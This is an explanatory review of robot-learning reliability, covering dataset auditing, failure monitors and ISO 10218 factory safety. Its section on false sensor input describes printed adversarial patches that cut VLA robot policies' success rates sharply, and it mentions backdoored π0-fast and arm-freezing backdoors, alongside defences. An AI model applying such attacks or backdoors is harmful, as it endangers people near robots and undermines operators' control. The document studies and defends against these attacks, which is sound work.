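Physical-consistency checks compare the recorded values with one another. *UniWAM* (2026) describes a procedure that fits a smooth curve to each joint's movement to screen for abrupt jumps. It then uses cross-correlation to look for delays. The program slides the record of the arm's state, s, along the record of its actions, a, and finds the time shift k that gives the largest value of

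sum over t of s(t + k) × a(t)

The lag is the time shift at which the two records match best. Even an arm that works properly takes a moment to follow its commands, so the engineer needs to know how much lag is normal for that robot.

This method would miss two of the faults that Han and colleagues found. If a file stores the same values as states and actions, they match perfectly, so a rule that rejects only poor matches will accept the file. If the states and actions agree but the camera is a second late, comparing states with actions won't reveal the delay. To detect it, an engineer also has to estimate movement from the video.

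### What human inspectors can see

People can spot errors that are hard to detect with a program, such as an operator bumping a cupboard or putting an object down unsteadily. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually thorough inspection of about 310,000 episodes. At the end of each day, staff checked a random sample and reported problems to the operators. Quality-control staff then reviewed the remaining videos against twelve criteria, including jerky movement, repeated attempts to grasp an object, failed placement and frozen images. They recorded when each problem occurred, and the team discarded, corrected or re-recorded the episode.

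Yet Han and colleagues later found corrupted files, zero poses and duplicated values in the same dataset. Some of these faults may have arisen after the inspection, when the files were converted or uploaded. Inspectors may have missed others, because a video can look normal while its joint log contains only zeros. Human inspectors and automatic checks find different errors, so neither can replace the other.

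Watching every video also takes a lot of work. RoboMIND 2.0 contains more than 1,000 hours of recordings, and its staff went through some footage frame by frame.

### Correct movements with the wrong instruction

In some episodes, the robot does something sensible but the instruction describes another task, as when it opens an oven in an episode labelled "close the oven". *Auditing Instruction–Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) looks for these mismatches, which file and physics checks will accept.

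Their method compares each episode with others in the dataset. It turns the head-camera video, the wrist-camera video and the joint data into separate sets of numbers in which similar episodes are close together. For each source, it finds the 30 most similar episodes and counts their instructions, weighting closer matches more heavily. It also measures how close the episode is to the average for each instruction. It then combines the two results into a probability for every possible instruction.

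The three sources may disagree, for instance because something blocks a camera. The method therefore weights each source by how decisive its answer is:

r = 1 − H / log C

Here C is the number of possible instructions and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If a source gives one instruction a probability of 1, H is 0 and r is 1. If it gives all instructions the same probability, H equals log C and the source has no weight. The method then combines the weighted sources, and if the most likely instruction differs from the recorded one, it flags the episode and suggests a replacement.

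Holk and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving 30% of episodes the wrong instruction, so their results don't measure how common such errors are naturally. In one test, they trained policies using π0.5, a successor to the π0 model, on 1,260 recordings of a real robot that had to find, approach, pick up and place a mug or a piece of paper. The policy trained with all the wrong labels succeeded in 59 of 80 trials. Removing the flagged episodes raised this to 63, which could easily be chance. Keeping those episodes but replacing their instructions raised it from 59 to 72, a difference that chance in the trials is unlikely to explain.

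When Holk and colleagues removed the mislabelled episodes, success at placing objects fell from 10 to 8 out of 20 trials, while relabelling them raised it to 13. A plausible explanation is that the movements in those episodes were still useful, so deleting them removed examples of how to move the arm. On a second real dataset, relabelling raised success from 25 to 31 out of 40 trials. The samples are small, and all these differences are compatible with chance.

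In simulation, the benefit of removing flagged episodes depended on whether the robot needed the instruction. Success rose from 58.7% to 77.5% on LIBERO-Goal, whose tasks depend heavily on the instruction. It hardly changed on LIBERO-10 and fell slightly on LIBERO-Object, from 86.2% to 83.2%. A policy can do well on some of these tasks by recognising the scene and ignoring the instruction.

Holk and colleagues checked this explanation by putting the robot in familiar LIBERO-Object scenes and asking it for an object other than the usual one. The policy trained on the faulty labels grasped the requested object 28.3% of the time and the usual one 40.3%. After filtering, these figures were 41.4% and 14.3%. The normal test had therefore hidden much of the damage. A buyer who tests a robot with only one sensible task in each scene could miss it too.

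The method is less suited to open collections because it assumes that most labels are correct and that the dataset uses a fixed list of instructions, with several examples of each. If everybody in a project misunderstands an instruction in the same way, the wrong label will match its neighbours and the method will miss it.

### Scores that look for harmful episodes

An episode can have the right instruction and accurate readings and still record a mistake by the operator. Developers have proposed scoring each episode automatically, for example by how smooth it is or how closely it resembles others, so that they can drop the worst. In two studies from June 2026, Aarav Bedi of the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether dropping low-scoring episodes improves the policy.

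*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven scores for choosing demonstrations, using a simple simulation of a robot picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. Bedi spoiled 40% of the demonstrations, in one version of the experiment by adding shaking or detours or cutting episodes short, and in another by making the gripper open while it was carrying the object. Bedi then used each score to choose 150 episodes, trained a policy on them three times, and ran 50 trials after each training run.

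He measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen clean episode above a randomly chosen defective one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the score ranks the defective episode higher more often than not.

An isolation forest, which looks for statistically unusual episodes, used only the robot's actions. It reached 0.97 on the shaking and similar faults but only 0.54 on the dropped objects. The two scores that also used the arm's path detected the drops better. The one that compared each episode with its nearest neighbours reached 0.86, and the one that compared it with the typical path reached 0.76.

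The policy trained on the spoiled mixture with dropped objects succeeded 36.0% of the time, against 62.7% for one trained only on clean episodes. Choosing episodes by nearest neighbours raised success to 48.0%, while comparing them with the typical path gave 37.3%. The other scores did not clearly improve success. Bedi writes in his introduction that some made the policy worse, but he reports in his results section that those differences were within the variation between training runs.

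The results for shaking and similar faults are even noisier. The smoothness score ranked those episodes no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, yet the policy trained using that score succeeded 70.0% of the time, almost matching the 72.0% for clean data. There were only three training runs, so the high success rate may well have been luck.

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) used a more realistic LIBERO task, in which a robot carries a bowl to a plate. This time the gripper opened too early in 64 of the 80 demonstrations. For each score, Bedi kept the 60 highest-scoring demonstrations, trained three policies on them, and ran 30 trials of each policy. The table compares results for dropped objects in both studies.

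| How Bedi chose the episodes | Simple simulation: AUROC | Simple simulation: success | LIBERO: AUROC | LIBERO: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 36.0% | – | 3.3% |
| Clean episodes only | – | 62.7% | – | 93.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 48.0% | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Similarity to typical path | 0.76 | 37.3% | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Isolation forest | 0.54 | 35.3% | 0.44 | 3.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27.3% | 0.45 | 63.3% |
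| Time at which the gripper opens | Not tested | Not tested | 0.80 | 13.3% |

In LIBERO, the score that best detected defective episodes produced one of the worst policies. Bedi concludes that developers should judge a score by the policy it produces. That advice seems right, but the second study is weak evidence for it. He kept 60 episodes when only 16 were clean, so at least 44 of the 60 (73%) were defective. The full dataset was 80% defective, and the policy trained on it succeeded 3.3% of the time. Bedi does not explain how such a small change in the mixture could raise success to 90%. The nearest-neighbour results also had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points between training runs.

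His warning about episode length is more convincing. Defective LIBERO episodes ran to the limit of 500 steps, while successful ones ended after about 325. Five scores separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but when Bedi cut every episode to 324 steps, their AUROCs fell to between 0.44 and 0.76. The scores had largely measured episode length, so they would be useless in a dataset where clean and defective episodes are equally long.

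### Successful demonstrations that train badly

Even if a developer could remove every recording error and every failed attempt, some of the remaining demonstrations might still make the robot worse. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl and put it in a rack, but a robot that copies this grip may let the spoon slip. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) present Demo-SCORE, a method for finding such demonstrations. They started with datasets in which every attempt had succeeded.

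Demo-SCORE first trains a policy on all the demonstrations. The developers run the robot with versions of the policy saved at several points during training and record which attempts succeed. They use these attempts to train a small classifier that predicts success from the robot's state. They test the classifier on attempts by a different saved version, to avoid choosing one that only recognises the behaviour of a single version. They then use the classifier to rate the original demonstrations, discard those below a threshold, and train again. As few as ten attempts per saved version can be enough.

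Chen and colleagues report that training without the rejected episodes gave success rates 15 to 35 percentage points higher than training on all the demonstrations, both in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. An inspector checking for accuracy would have had no reason to reject those episodes, because the instruction was right and the task had succeeded. Chen and colleagues say even experts can find unreliable techniques hard to spot.

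*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) more directly estimates the value of each demonstration, defined as how much the robot's success rate would change if that demonstration counted slightly more in training. Retraining the policy once for every demonstration would measure this effect but would take a great deal of computation. *CUPID* instead uses an influence function, which estimates the effect from a single trained policy by calculating how a small change in one demonstration's weight would alter the policy's parameters and therefore its actions.

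The developers run the policy several times and give each trial a result R, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. For every action in a trial, they estimate how much the demonstration d made that action more likely. Its overall score is then

score(d) ≈ average over trials of [R × average influence of d on the trial's actions]

A demonstration scores well if training on it made the policy more likely to take the actions seen in successful trials, and badly if it made the actions in failed trials more likely. Developers can use the scores to remove demonstrations from a dataset or to choose which new ones to add. Agia and colleagues report state-of-the-art results with one kind of policy on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark, using less than 33% of the data, and similar gains on real robots. They also found that choosing demonstrations by common measures of quality sometimes gave worse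 results than choosing at random.

Both methods depend on what happens in the trials. If no trial includes a wet spoon, a demonstration of how to hold one may look worthless. A developer who removes the demonstration could end up with a robot that does better in the laboratory but worse in a kitchen.

### When failures are useful

Much of this cleaning makes sense because behavioural cloning copies every recorded action. Other methods also learn from the outcome of each attempt, so a failure may be worth keeping. Hou and colleagues trained a policy with implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that uses existing recordings. The method estimates how well attempts usually turn out from each situation, then gives more weight to actions that led to better results. They say this lets the robot imitate successful behaviour while avoiding failures. Their full system outperformed the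 imitation-based policies they compared it with, but it also included a separate planning model, so the comparison does not show how much the failures contributed.

*Rollout then Recycle* (2026) releases failures for others to study. Its 3,718 episodes include 600 human demonstrations, and the rest come from tests of seven policies on twelve tasks. The robots failed in 2,288 episodes, succeeded in 724, and completed the task imperfectly in 106. A developer who kept only full successes would discard 64% of the dataset. Researchers can use the release's labels to test whether training on that 64% makes a better robot, which the release itself does not show.

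Imperfect demonstrations may also contain useful recoveries. Hou and colleagues' inspectors counted a second attempt at a grasp as a defect, but a robot trained only on perfect first attempts has no example of what to do after a miss. Such episodes may help explain the recoveries that Tedrake reported in the ICRA debate. Chen and colleagues suggest that varied demonstrations can help early in training, even if they hurt in the final stage. A developer might therefore use a clumsy episode in early training and leave it out of the final stage.

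This makes accurate labels more important. If a robot drops a cup and the episode is labelled "failure", a suitable method can learn to avoid the drop, but the same method may learn to repeat it if the episode is labelled "success". Gao and colleagues therefore distinguish real failures, which can be valid training data, from records with corrupted or unsupported labels.

### Accurate data and useful data

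The most harmful errors are probably those that repeatedly push the robot toward the same mistake. In Bedi's simple simulation, dropped objects reduced success by about 27 percentage points, compared with 17 for shaking and similar faults. He explains that random shaking partly cancels out over many demonstrations, while opening the gripper at the wrong moment does not. By the same reasoning, a constant delay or wrong unit throughout a dataset could be very harmful, although none of these studies measured its effect on a robot. Wrong instructions can also teach a consistent mistake when the scene does not reveal the task. A file too corrupted to open is less worrying because it only reduces the amount of data.

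The harm these errors do in practice also depends on how often they occur. The experiments spoiled 30%, 40% or 80% of episodes to make the effects easy to measure. Nobody in these studies counted how often operators release an object early or attach the wrong instruction in ordinary datasets. The results support the weak reading of the verify-first claim, that bad data can be an important source of failure, but they don't show what share of real robots' failures it causes.

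Verified data is therefore not always useful. The spoon demonstration is accurate but may make a policy worse. A recording with the wrong instruction is inaccurate, but its movements can help once somebody corrects the label. Accuracy depends on what happened during the recording, so a careful team can check it once and pass the result on with the file. Usefulness also depends on the robot, the task, the training method and the other episodes in the dataset, so when any of these changes, the developer has to train the policy and test it again, even if every recording is accurate.

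## False sensor input while the robot is working

A policy trained on sound data can still fail if it acts on a false sensor reading. Suppose the arm from the block-and-tray example closes its gripper on empty air. Somebody may have replaced the camera's image on its way to the computer. The camera may have slipped on its mount, so that every block seems to be three centimetres to the left. The camera may be working but filming a printed picture of a block. The same failure can also happen with an accurate image, if the block is on a glass table and no training episode included one.

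Authentication can reliably detect only the replaced image. If each image carries a signature and a running counter, the computer can reject one that somebody has changed, swapped or replayed, as long as the signing key stays secret. The slipped camera, the printed picture and the glass table all produce images with valid signatures.

| Fault | Example | Does authentication detect it? | What else may detect it |
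|---|---|---|---|
| Altered message | Somebody substitutes an old image | Yes, if the key is secret and messages carry a counter | Comparison with another sensor |
| Faulty sensor | The camera has slipped on its mount | No | Comparison with another sensor, or recalibration |
| Misled sensor | The camera films a printed picture | No | Comparison with a different kind of sensor |
| Unfamiliar situation | The block is on a glass table | No | A detector that watches for novelty or failure |

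### Printed patterns in front of the camera

Several teams have tested how badly a printed pattern can mislead a robot. They compute a pattern that disrupts a policy's output, print it and place it in the camera's view. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a test on a real ROKAE arm controlled by OpenVLA, using a print 18 centimetres square that faced the overhead camera. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the print in view and 50 times without it. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other.

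Wang, Xu and Li (2026) report a similar drop in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. Their WidowX arm, also running OpenVLA, had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials normally and in 5 of 20 with a printed patch in view. Such patches can work on tasks that the attacker has never seen, and on a company's private model if the company built it from a public one that the attacker can study.

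Both drops are far too large to be chance. The patch's pattern probably matters most, because Wang and colleagues found in simulation that a patch of random noise did much less harm than a designed one. Some of the effect could still come from having any strange object in view, since an unfamiliar word alone disrupted smolVLA.

The effect of a patch also depends on the model. Li and colleagues put a printed patch in front of a real Franka arm running π0-fast, a relative of π0, and the robot failed 42.5% of the time. They don't say how often the same policy failed without the patch. A backdoored version of π0-fast on the same arm failed 40% of its normal tasks, so the patch may have had little effect. In simulation, the same kind of patch made OpenVLA fail every time, while π0-fast failed in about 25% of trials, including any it would have failed anyway. The two large drops on real robots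 are therefore better evidence about OpenVLA than about learned policies in general.

Wang and colleagues found that a much more ordinary object, a second robot arm, can also cause failures. When they added one to the simulated scene, average success across four sets of tasks fell from 68% to 4% for OpenVLA and from 92% to 45% for π0. Detectors that flag odd textures in the image did little better than chance, because a robot arm looks natural. Two identical arms working side by side might cause the same failures without an attacker, though nobody tested this on real robots. Training on episodes with two arms in view might prevent it.

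### Checking one sensor against another

A second, independent measurement can reveal an altered message, a faulty sensor or a misled one. Suppose a mobile robot estimates its position both from its camera and from the turning of its wheels, and the two estimates differ by 0.30 metres along the corridor and not at all across it. Some difference is normal, because both estimates are noisy. Let the standard deviation of the difference be 0.10 metres on each axis, which is what two sensors with independent errors of about 0.07 metres each would give. The engineer divides each difference by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them:

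d² = (0.30 / 0.10)² + (0 / 0.10)² = 9.0

If both sensors are healthy and their errors follow a normal distribution, d² exceeds 5.99 in 5% of checks and 9.21 in 1% of them. At a d² of 9.0, the robot would raise an alarm under the 95% threshold (5.99) but carry on under the 99% threshold (9.21).

The lower threshold catches more faults but also causes more needless stops. If one sensor is off by 0.30 metres, noise will make the measured difference vary, and d² will exceed 5.99 in about 77% of checks but 9.21 in only about 55%. At ten independent checks a second, a healthy robot would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average with the lower threshold and every ten seconds with the higher one, both too often for any factory to accept.

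With two axes, the chance that a healthy robot exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/2). To get about one false alarm in an eight-hour shift of 288,000 checks, T has to be about 25, which corresponds to a difference of half a metre. A constant error of 0.30 metres would exceed the threshold in about 3% of checks. The robot would typically run for three or four seconds before the alarm, and it would probably miss a fault that lasted half a second.

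Averaging makes constant errors easier to detect. If the errors are independent, the average of ten successive differences has a standard deviation of about 0.03 metres, so a constant error of 0.30 metres gives a d² of about 90, far above any of these thresholds. But ten checks take a second, and a robot moving at one metre a second travels a metre in that time. Successive errors are also often not independent. Wheels that slip on a wet floor keep slipping in the same direction, so averaging won't remove the error.

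The test also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. A third estimate can identify it, unless two of the three share a cause of error.

A policy with several sensors does not necessarily compare their readings. π0 receives joint positions as well as images, yet the second arm still halved its success. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of combining different kinds of sensor among the field's overlooked problems.

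Wang and colleagues' program explicitly compares where the robot's arm should appear in the camera image with where the policy's internal image features look most like a robot. It calculates the expected area from the robot's joint sensors, its known shape and the camera's calibration. If the two places are farther apart than a set threshold, the program raises an alarm. It then finds the parts of the image outside the expected arm area that contribute most to the disagreement, and hides the most suspicious ones from the policy until the disagreement falls below the threshold.

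On the real WidowX arm, the program detected the patch in all 20 trials, and the robot completed 16 of them, compared with 5 without the defence. Wang and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for the real arm. In simulation, when no patch was present, the defence barely changed the success rate. The researchers also designed patches to evade detection, and those that went undetected did little harm.

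The method relies on correct joint readings. It also can't detect a pattern that changes only how the policy sees the duck, because the joint sensors measure the arm, not the duck. Checking the duck's position would require another sensor, such as a depth camera.

### Detecting failure when the sensors agree

When the block is on a glass table, all the sensors may be right and agree with one another. One approach is to detect novelty by measuring how far the current image is from those in past successful runs. This produces many false alarms because a policy can often cope with something new. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) gave simulated robots boxes of unfamiliar sizes to close. The robots succeeded in 41% of runs, and all three detectors based on image similarity raised an alarm in every successful run.

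Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, checks the robot's actions. Many policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. A working policy should make roughly the same choices in the overlap, while a failing one may plan to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later on the right. Since a policy can have several good options, Sentinel samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

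This check misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting a cup in the wrong place. Sentinel also sends video to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing. One such model took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

On a real robot pushing a chair, the plan comparison caught 8 of 10 failures and the video check caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. These samples are small, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

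Requiring two warning signs at once can also reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the images are unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are unusually scattered. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so a detector that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5. On a task where a real robot folds a rope into a pretzel, checking only for unfamiliar images scored 0.72, checking only for scattered actions scored 0.82, and requiring both scored 0.85.

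### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

Sentinel and FIPER both use conformal prediction to set a mathematical limit on false alarms. In a simple version, the alarm threshold is the highest warning score from ten successful calibration runs. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/11, or about 9%. With M calibration runs the limit is 1/(M + 1), so limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 successful runs requires 999 calibration runs. Both projects used ten for their real robots.

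The limit doesn't cover missed failures, because the calibration uses only successful runs. It also assumes that conditions haven't changed, which isn't true in an unfamiliar situation. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a real arm facing new objects, clutter, lighting and starting positions. It measured them by F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On runs by π0, an existing detector called SAFE scored 0.41. An improved version, trained and calibrated on runs with deliberate changes to the scene and the instruction, scored 0.54. Both scores are below the 0.73 that a rule raising an alarm on every run would have achieved.

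Constant alarms would be useless in practice, since the robot would never finish anything, but F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left alone. The high score for constant alarms mostly reflects how often the robot failed, about 58% of runs. Still, a detector that scores well below that must be missing many failures. Results were better with π0-fast, where SAFE scored 0.75 and the improved version 0.81, against 0.77 for constant alarms.

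A detector that does well in the laboratory can also be a nuisance on a more reliable robot. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the state that a planned movement will lead to and estimates the risk of failure before the robot moves. On three real tasks, its monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking cubes. The prediction added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy already needed, so computing time is not a major obstacle.

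A balanced accuracy of 0.80 could mean that the monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful runs. The cube-picking policy failed half the time, so 1,000 runs would produce 400 correct alarms and 100 false ones. If a better policy failed only 5% of the time and the monitor's rates stayed the same, 1,000 runs would produce 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones. More than four in five alarms would then be false, and workers would soon start to ignore them.

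The timing of an alarm is also hard to judge. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through simulated runs frame by frame and marked when each failure began. They give examples in which SAFE raised the alarm too early or too late. They blame its training, which labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even when the robot was still doing well. The timing scores in *ReAP* and FIPER have a related weakness. An alarm scores higher the earlier it comes in a failed run, so one in the first second scores highest, even if nothing had gone wrong yet and the detector was just lucky.

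### What signing every reading would add

In his crypto.news piece, Levin proposes that robots verify their readings "cryptographically, redundantly, and in real time". Cryptographic verification would stop somebody on the robot's network from feeding it old or invented images. It would also make cross-checks harder to defeat. Without it, an attacker who could rewrite both the images and the joint readings could make them agree. Wang and colleagues assume that the joint readings are trustworthy, and signing the readings would give some grounds for that assumption.

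Cryptography would not have stopped the printed patches, and it doesn't stop most spoofing, in which an attacker sends a false signal to a genuine sensor. If someone shines a well-timed laser into a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, the lidar may detect an obstacle that isn't there and produce a false reading with a valid signature.

The proposal's redundancy could catch some spoofing and drift, even without signatures. Neither redundancy nor signatures help with the glass table, where a robot could confirm that every reading is authentic and accurate and still be unable to work out how to pick up the block.

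### When stopping is unsafe

Levin also expects verified robots to reject corrupted inputs before acting on them. But a robot that rejects an image still has to do something without it. A worn connector that changes a few bits will also make the signature check fail, so a robot that rejects every image that fails the check might lose its camera feed several times a minute.

Liu and colleagues list four responses to an alarm: stop, plan again, switch to a fallback, or ask a person. In their real-robot tests they only recorded the alarms and let the robot carry on, so the results don't show how many failures any of these responses would have prevented.

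A protective stop in a factory halts the robot, which is usually right for an arm above an empty table. Stopping may be wrong for a robot that is supporting a patient's weight or holding a pan over a flame, or for a driverless car in a fast lane. Pulling over can also do harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which action is safest at each stage of a task.

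Slowing down is often a good compromise because it gives the checks more time. At 0.2 metres a second, the mobile robot would travel only 20 centimetres during the one-second average. Asking a person also takes time, and the same fault may mislead a remote operator who sees only the robot's camera image. An operator would notice a strange printed pattern at once but might not realise that the camera had slipped three centimetres.

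Some robots could continue without the doubtful part of the input, as the WidowX arm did when the program hid the patch. It still failed in 4 of 20 trials, which is tolerable when handling a toy duck but would not be in surgery. The fallback shouldn't depend on the suspect sensor. If the camera is suspect, an arm can hold its position using its joint sensors, but if it uses the camera to find a path away from a person, it may move towards them.

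## Robots in factories

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop safely. An engineer can therefore assume that its learned policy may command any movement at any moment, and install separate equipment that stops the arm before it reaches anyone. This protection doesn't depend on what the policy learned, so it is the best answer to the strong reading of the verify-first claim.

Suppose the arm from the block-and-tray example is used in a factory. It moves plastic housings from a bin to a tray, and every few minutes a worker walks up to replace the bin. A fence closes off three sides of the work cell, and a laser scanner monitors the floor on the open fourth side.

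### From intended use to safety functions

The main international standard for such robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, both revised in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats the robot as partly completed machinery, since an arm with no gripper, task or cell can't yet do a job. Part 2 covers the finished application, from design and commissioning to operation and disposal. The introduction to Part 1 stresses that engineers can validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot alone. Since no arm is already safe for the open-sided cell when bought, the integrator, the company that builds the cell, has to validate the whole arrangement.

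Validation starts with the intended use. The integrator writes down what the arm will handle, how fast it will move and who will come near it. ISO 10218 assumes that the public is excluded from the workplace and that everyone near the robot is a working adult. The integrator also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker leaning in to free a jammed housing.

The risk assessment then lists the ways the cell could hurt someone and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. An engineer who programs a conventional robot knows its path in advance, but nobody can list all the movements a learned policy might make. The assessment therefore has to cover anything the motors can do within the arm's reach. The engineer does not have to predict the policy, but the cell may have to be larger or slower than one for a programmed robot.

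Where the design can't remove a risk, the integrator adds a guard or a safety function. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from IBF Solutions, lists examples of safety functions from Part 2 and the default reliability each one needs. Its author, Matthias Umbreit, works on ISO's robotics committee. Engineers grade reliability by performance level (PL), from a to e, or by safety integrity level (SIL). Higher letters and numbers mean fewer dangerous failures.

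| Safety function | What it does in the example | Default reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Stops the arm when the scanner detects the worker | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Emergency stop | Stops the arm when somebody presses a button | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Reduced speed | Limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second or less | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Stops the arm when a worker inside the cell releases a hand-held switch | PL d or SIL 2 |

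The emergency stop has the lowest requirement because it is a backup that works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. The 2011 edition required PL d for safety functions in general. Designers can now depart from a default if they do a fuller risk assessment. Umbreit calls the annex with these defaults informative, while the component maker IDEC lists an annex of performance requirements as normative, meaning binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. An integrator should check the standard before treating a default as optional.

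### How reliable a safety function has to be

In the interview *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the robot-control maker KEBA says that one way to meet the revised reliability requirement is a SIL 2 function with a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That limit equals one dangerous failure in about 2.3 million hours, or roughly 260 years of continuous running.

Nobody could show this by trials alone, because the 3/n rule would require about 6.8 million hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of relays, processors and other parts, and from how the circuits back each other up. A common design has two channels, each able to stop the arm alone, and a circuit that detects when the two channels differ.

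No comparable calculation exists for a learned policy. Its weights don't wear out at a known rate, and no handbook lists how often a network misjudges a bin of housings. A policy that makes 60 picks an hour and fails one in 100 fails 0.6 times an hour, more than a million times the limit for the safety function. Nearly all of those failures would be dropped or misplaced housings, so the two rates don't measure the same harm. But the gap shows why an engineer wouldn't rely on the policy to avoid people.

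KEBA's figure mainly covers equipment failures. A scanner that works correctly can still fail to protect people if an engineer has set its detection area too small.

### Keeping the arm away from people

To set the size of that area, the integrator can use speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm keeps moving only while everybody is far enough away. As Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain, external observer systems in the work cell provide this function. It can therefore operate without the policy. ISO published the method in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and IBF Solutions reports that Part 2 of ISO 10218 now includes that material. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives the formula for the minimum distance:

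Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person can walk before the arm stops. Sr is how far the arm moves while the system reacts, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or other body part that gets past the edge of the detection area before the sensor responds. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the arm moves towards them at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The three allowances total 0.20 metres. Then

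Sh = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

Sr = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

Sp = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

The scanner has to trigger the protective stop before anyone comes within 1.09 metres of the moving arm. The formula for this distance includes the arm's speed but not the policy's training data. A separate safety function can hold the speed to 1.0 metre a second whatever the policy commands, so poisoned episodes, wrong instructions or a one-second camera delay would not change the distance.

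The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance, so an arm that stops quickly helps. If the integrator limited the arm to 0.25 metres a second and it braked equally hard, it would stop in 0.075 seconds over about one centimetre, and the required distance would fall to about 0.51 metres. But the arm would take much longer to empty the bin, so the integrator might slow it only when somebody approaches.

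### Acceptance tests on site

The 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres have to come from measurements, because stopping time and distance depend on the arm's speed, posture and load. Part 1 of ISO 10218 includes a mandatory method for measuring them. The integrator then has to show that the installed cell behaves as the calculation assumes.

COVR, a European project on collaborative robot safety, published test protocols. Its *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) measures the gap between the robot and an obstacle after the robot has fully stopped. The required gap normally comes from the risk assessment. If it doesn't, testers can calculate it as C + Zd + Sh.

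In the housing cell, suppose a stand-in for the worker stays still while the arm approaches. The arm travels 0.10 metres during the reaction time and 0.15 metres while braking, which leaves 0.84 of the original 1.09 metres. If 0.03 metres of the allowances covers error in the robot's position, the gap after the arm stops must be at least 0.81 metres. A companion protocol, COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, uses a high-speed camera to take the measurement.

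The tester should drive the arm towards the stand-in at the highest permitted speed with the heaviest load, even if the policy would never make that movement in an ordinary shift. If the policy chose the movements, the test would only show that the arm stops from those movements.

This also makes retraining easier. Each new set of weights resets the count of clean picking trials to zero, but the stopping tests remain valid as long as the speed limit, load and safety equipment stay the same.

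### The data that safety functions still need

The protective stop depends on the scanner's readings. If the scanner misses the worker, or another object hides them, the arm keeps moving. If the readings arrive 0.2 seconds later than the engineer assumed, the person and the arm can move another (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.52 metres closer together, so the cell would need 1.61 metres instead of 1.09.

The stop also depends on a file of settings. If somebody changes the stopping time in that file from 0.3 seconds to 0.1, the calculated distance falls to 0.77 metres, and the worker can reach the arm while it is still moving. Checking the file against a hash of the approved settings would detect this change immediately, but would miss an approved figure that was wrong from the start, such as a stopping time that an engineer measured with an empty gripper and that is too short for a loaded one.

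Levin's cryptographic remedy is therefore useful here, though for much less data than he has in mind. A settings file changes rarely, and an engineer can check every number in it against a measurement, which nobody can do for thousands of hours of demonstrations.

The advantage shrinks if the integrator replaces the laser scanner with a camera and a learned person detector, because the detector's training data then affects whether the arm stops. If that data contains few people crouching beside a bin, the detector may miss one, and the safety function has the same weakness as the policy it was supposed to limit.

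### What the limits do not secure

A protective stop doesn't ensure that the arm does its job well. A backdoor that freezes the arm, like Bühler and Schutera's, would hurt nobody in a properly limited cell but could stop production for a day. An arm whose policy was trained on wrong instructions could put housings in the wrong tray all week without going near a person.

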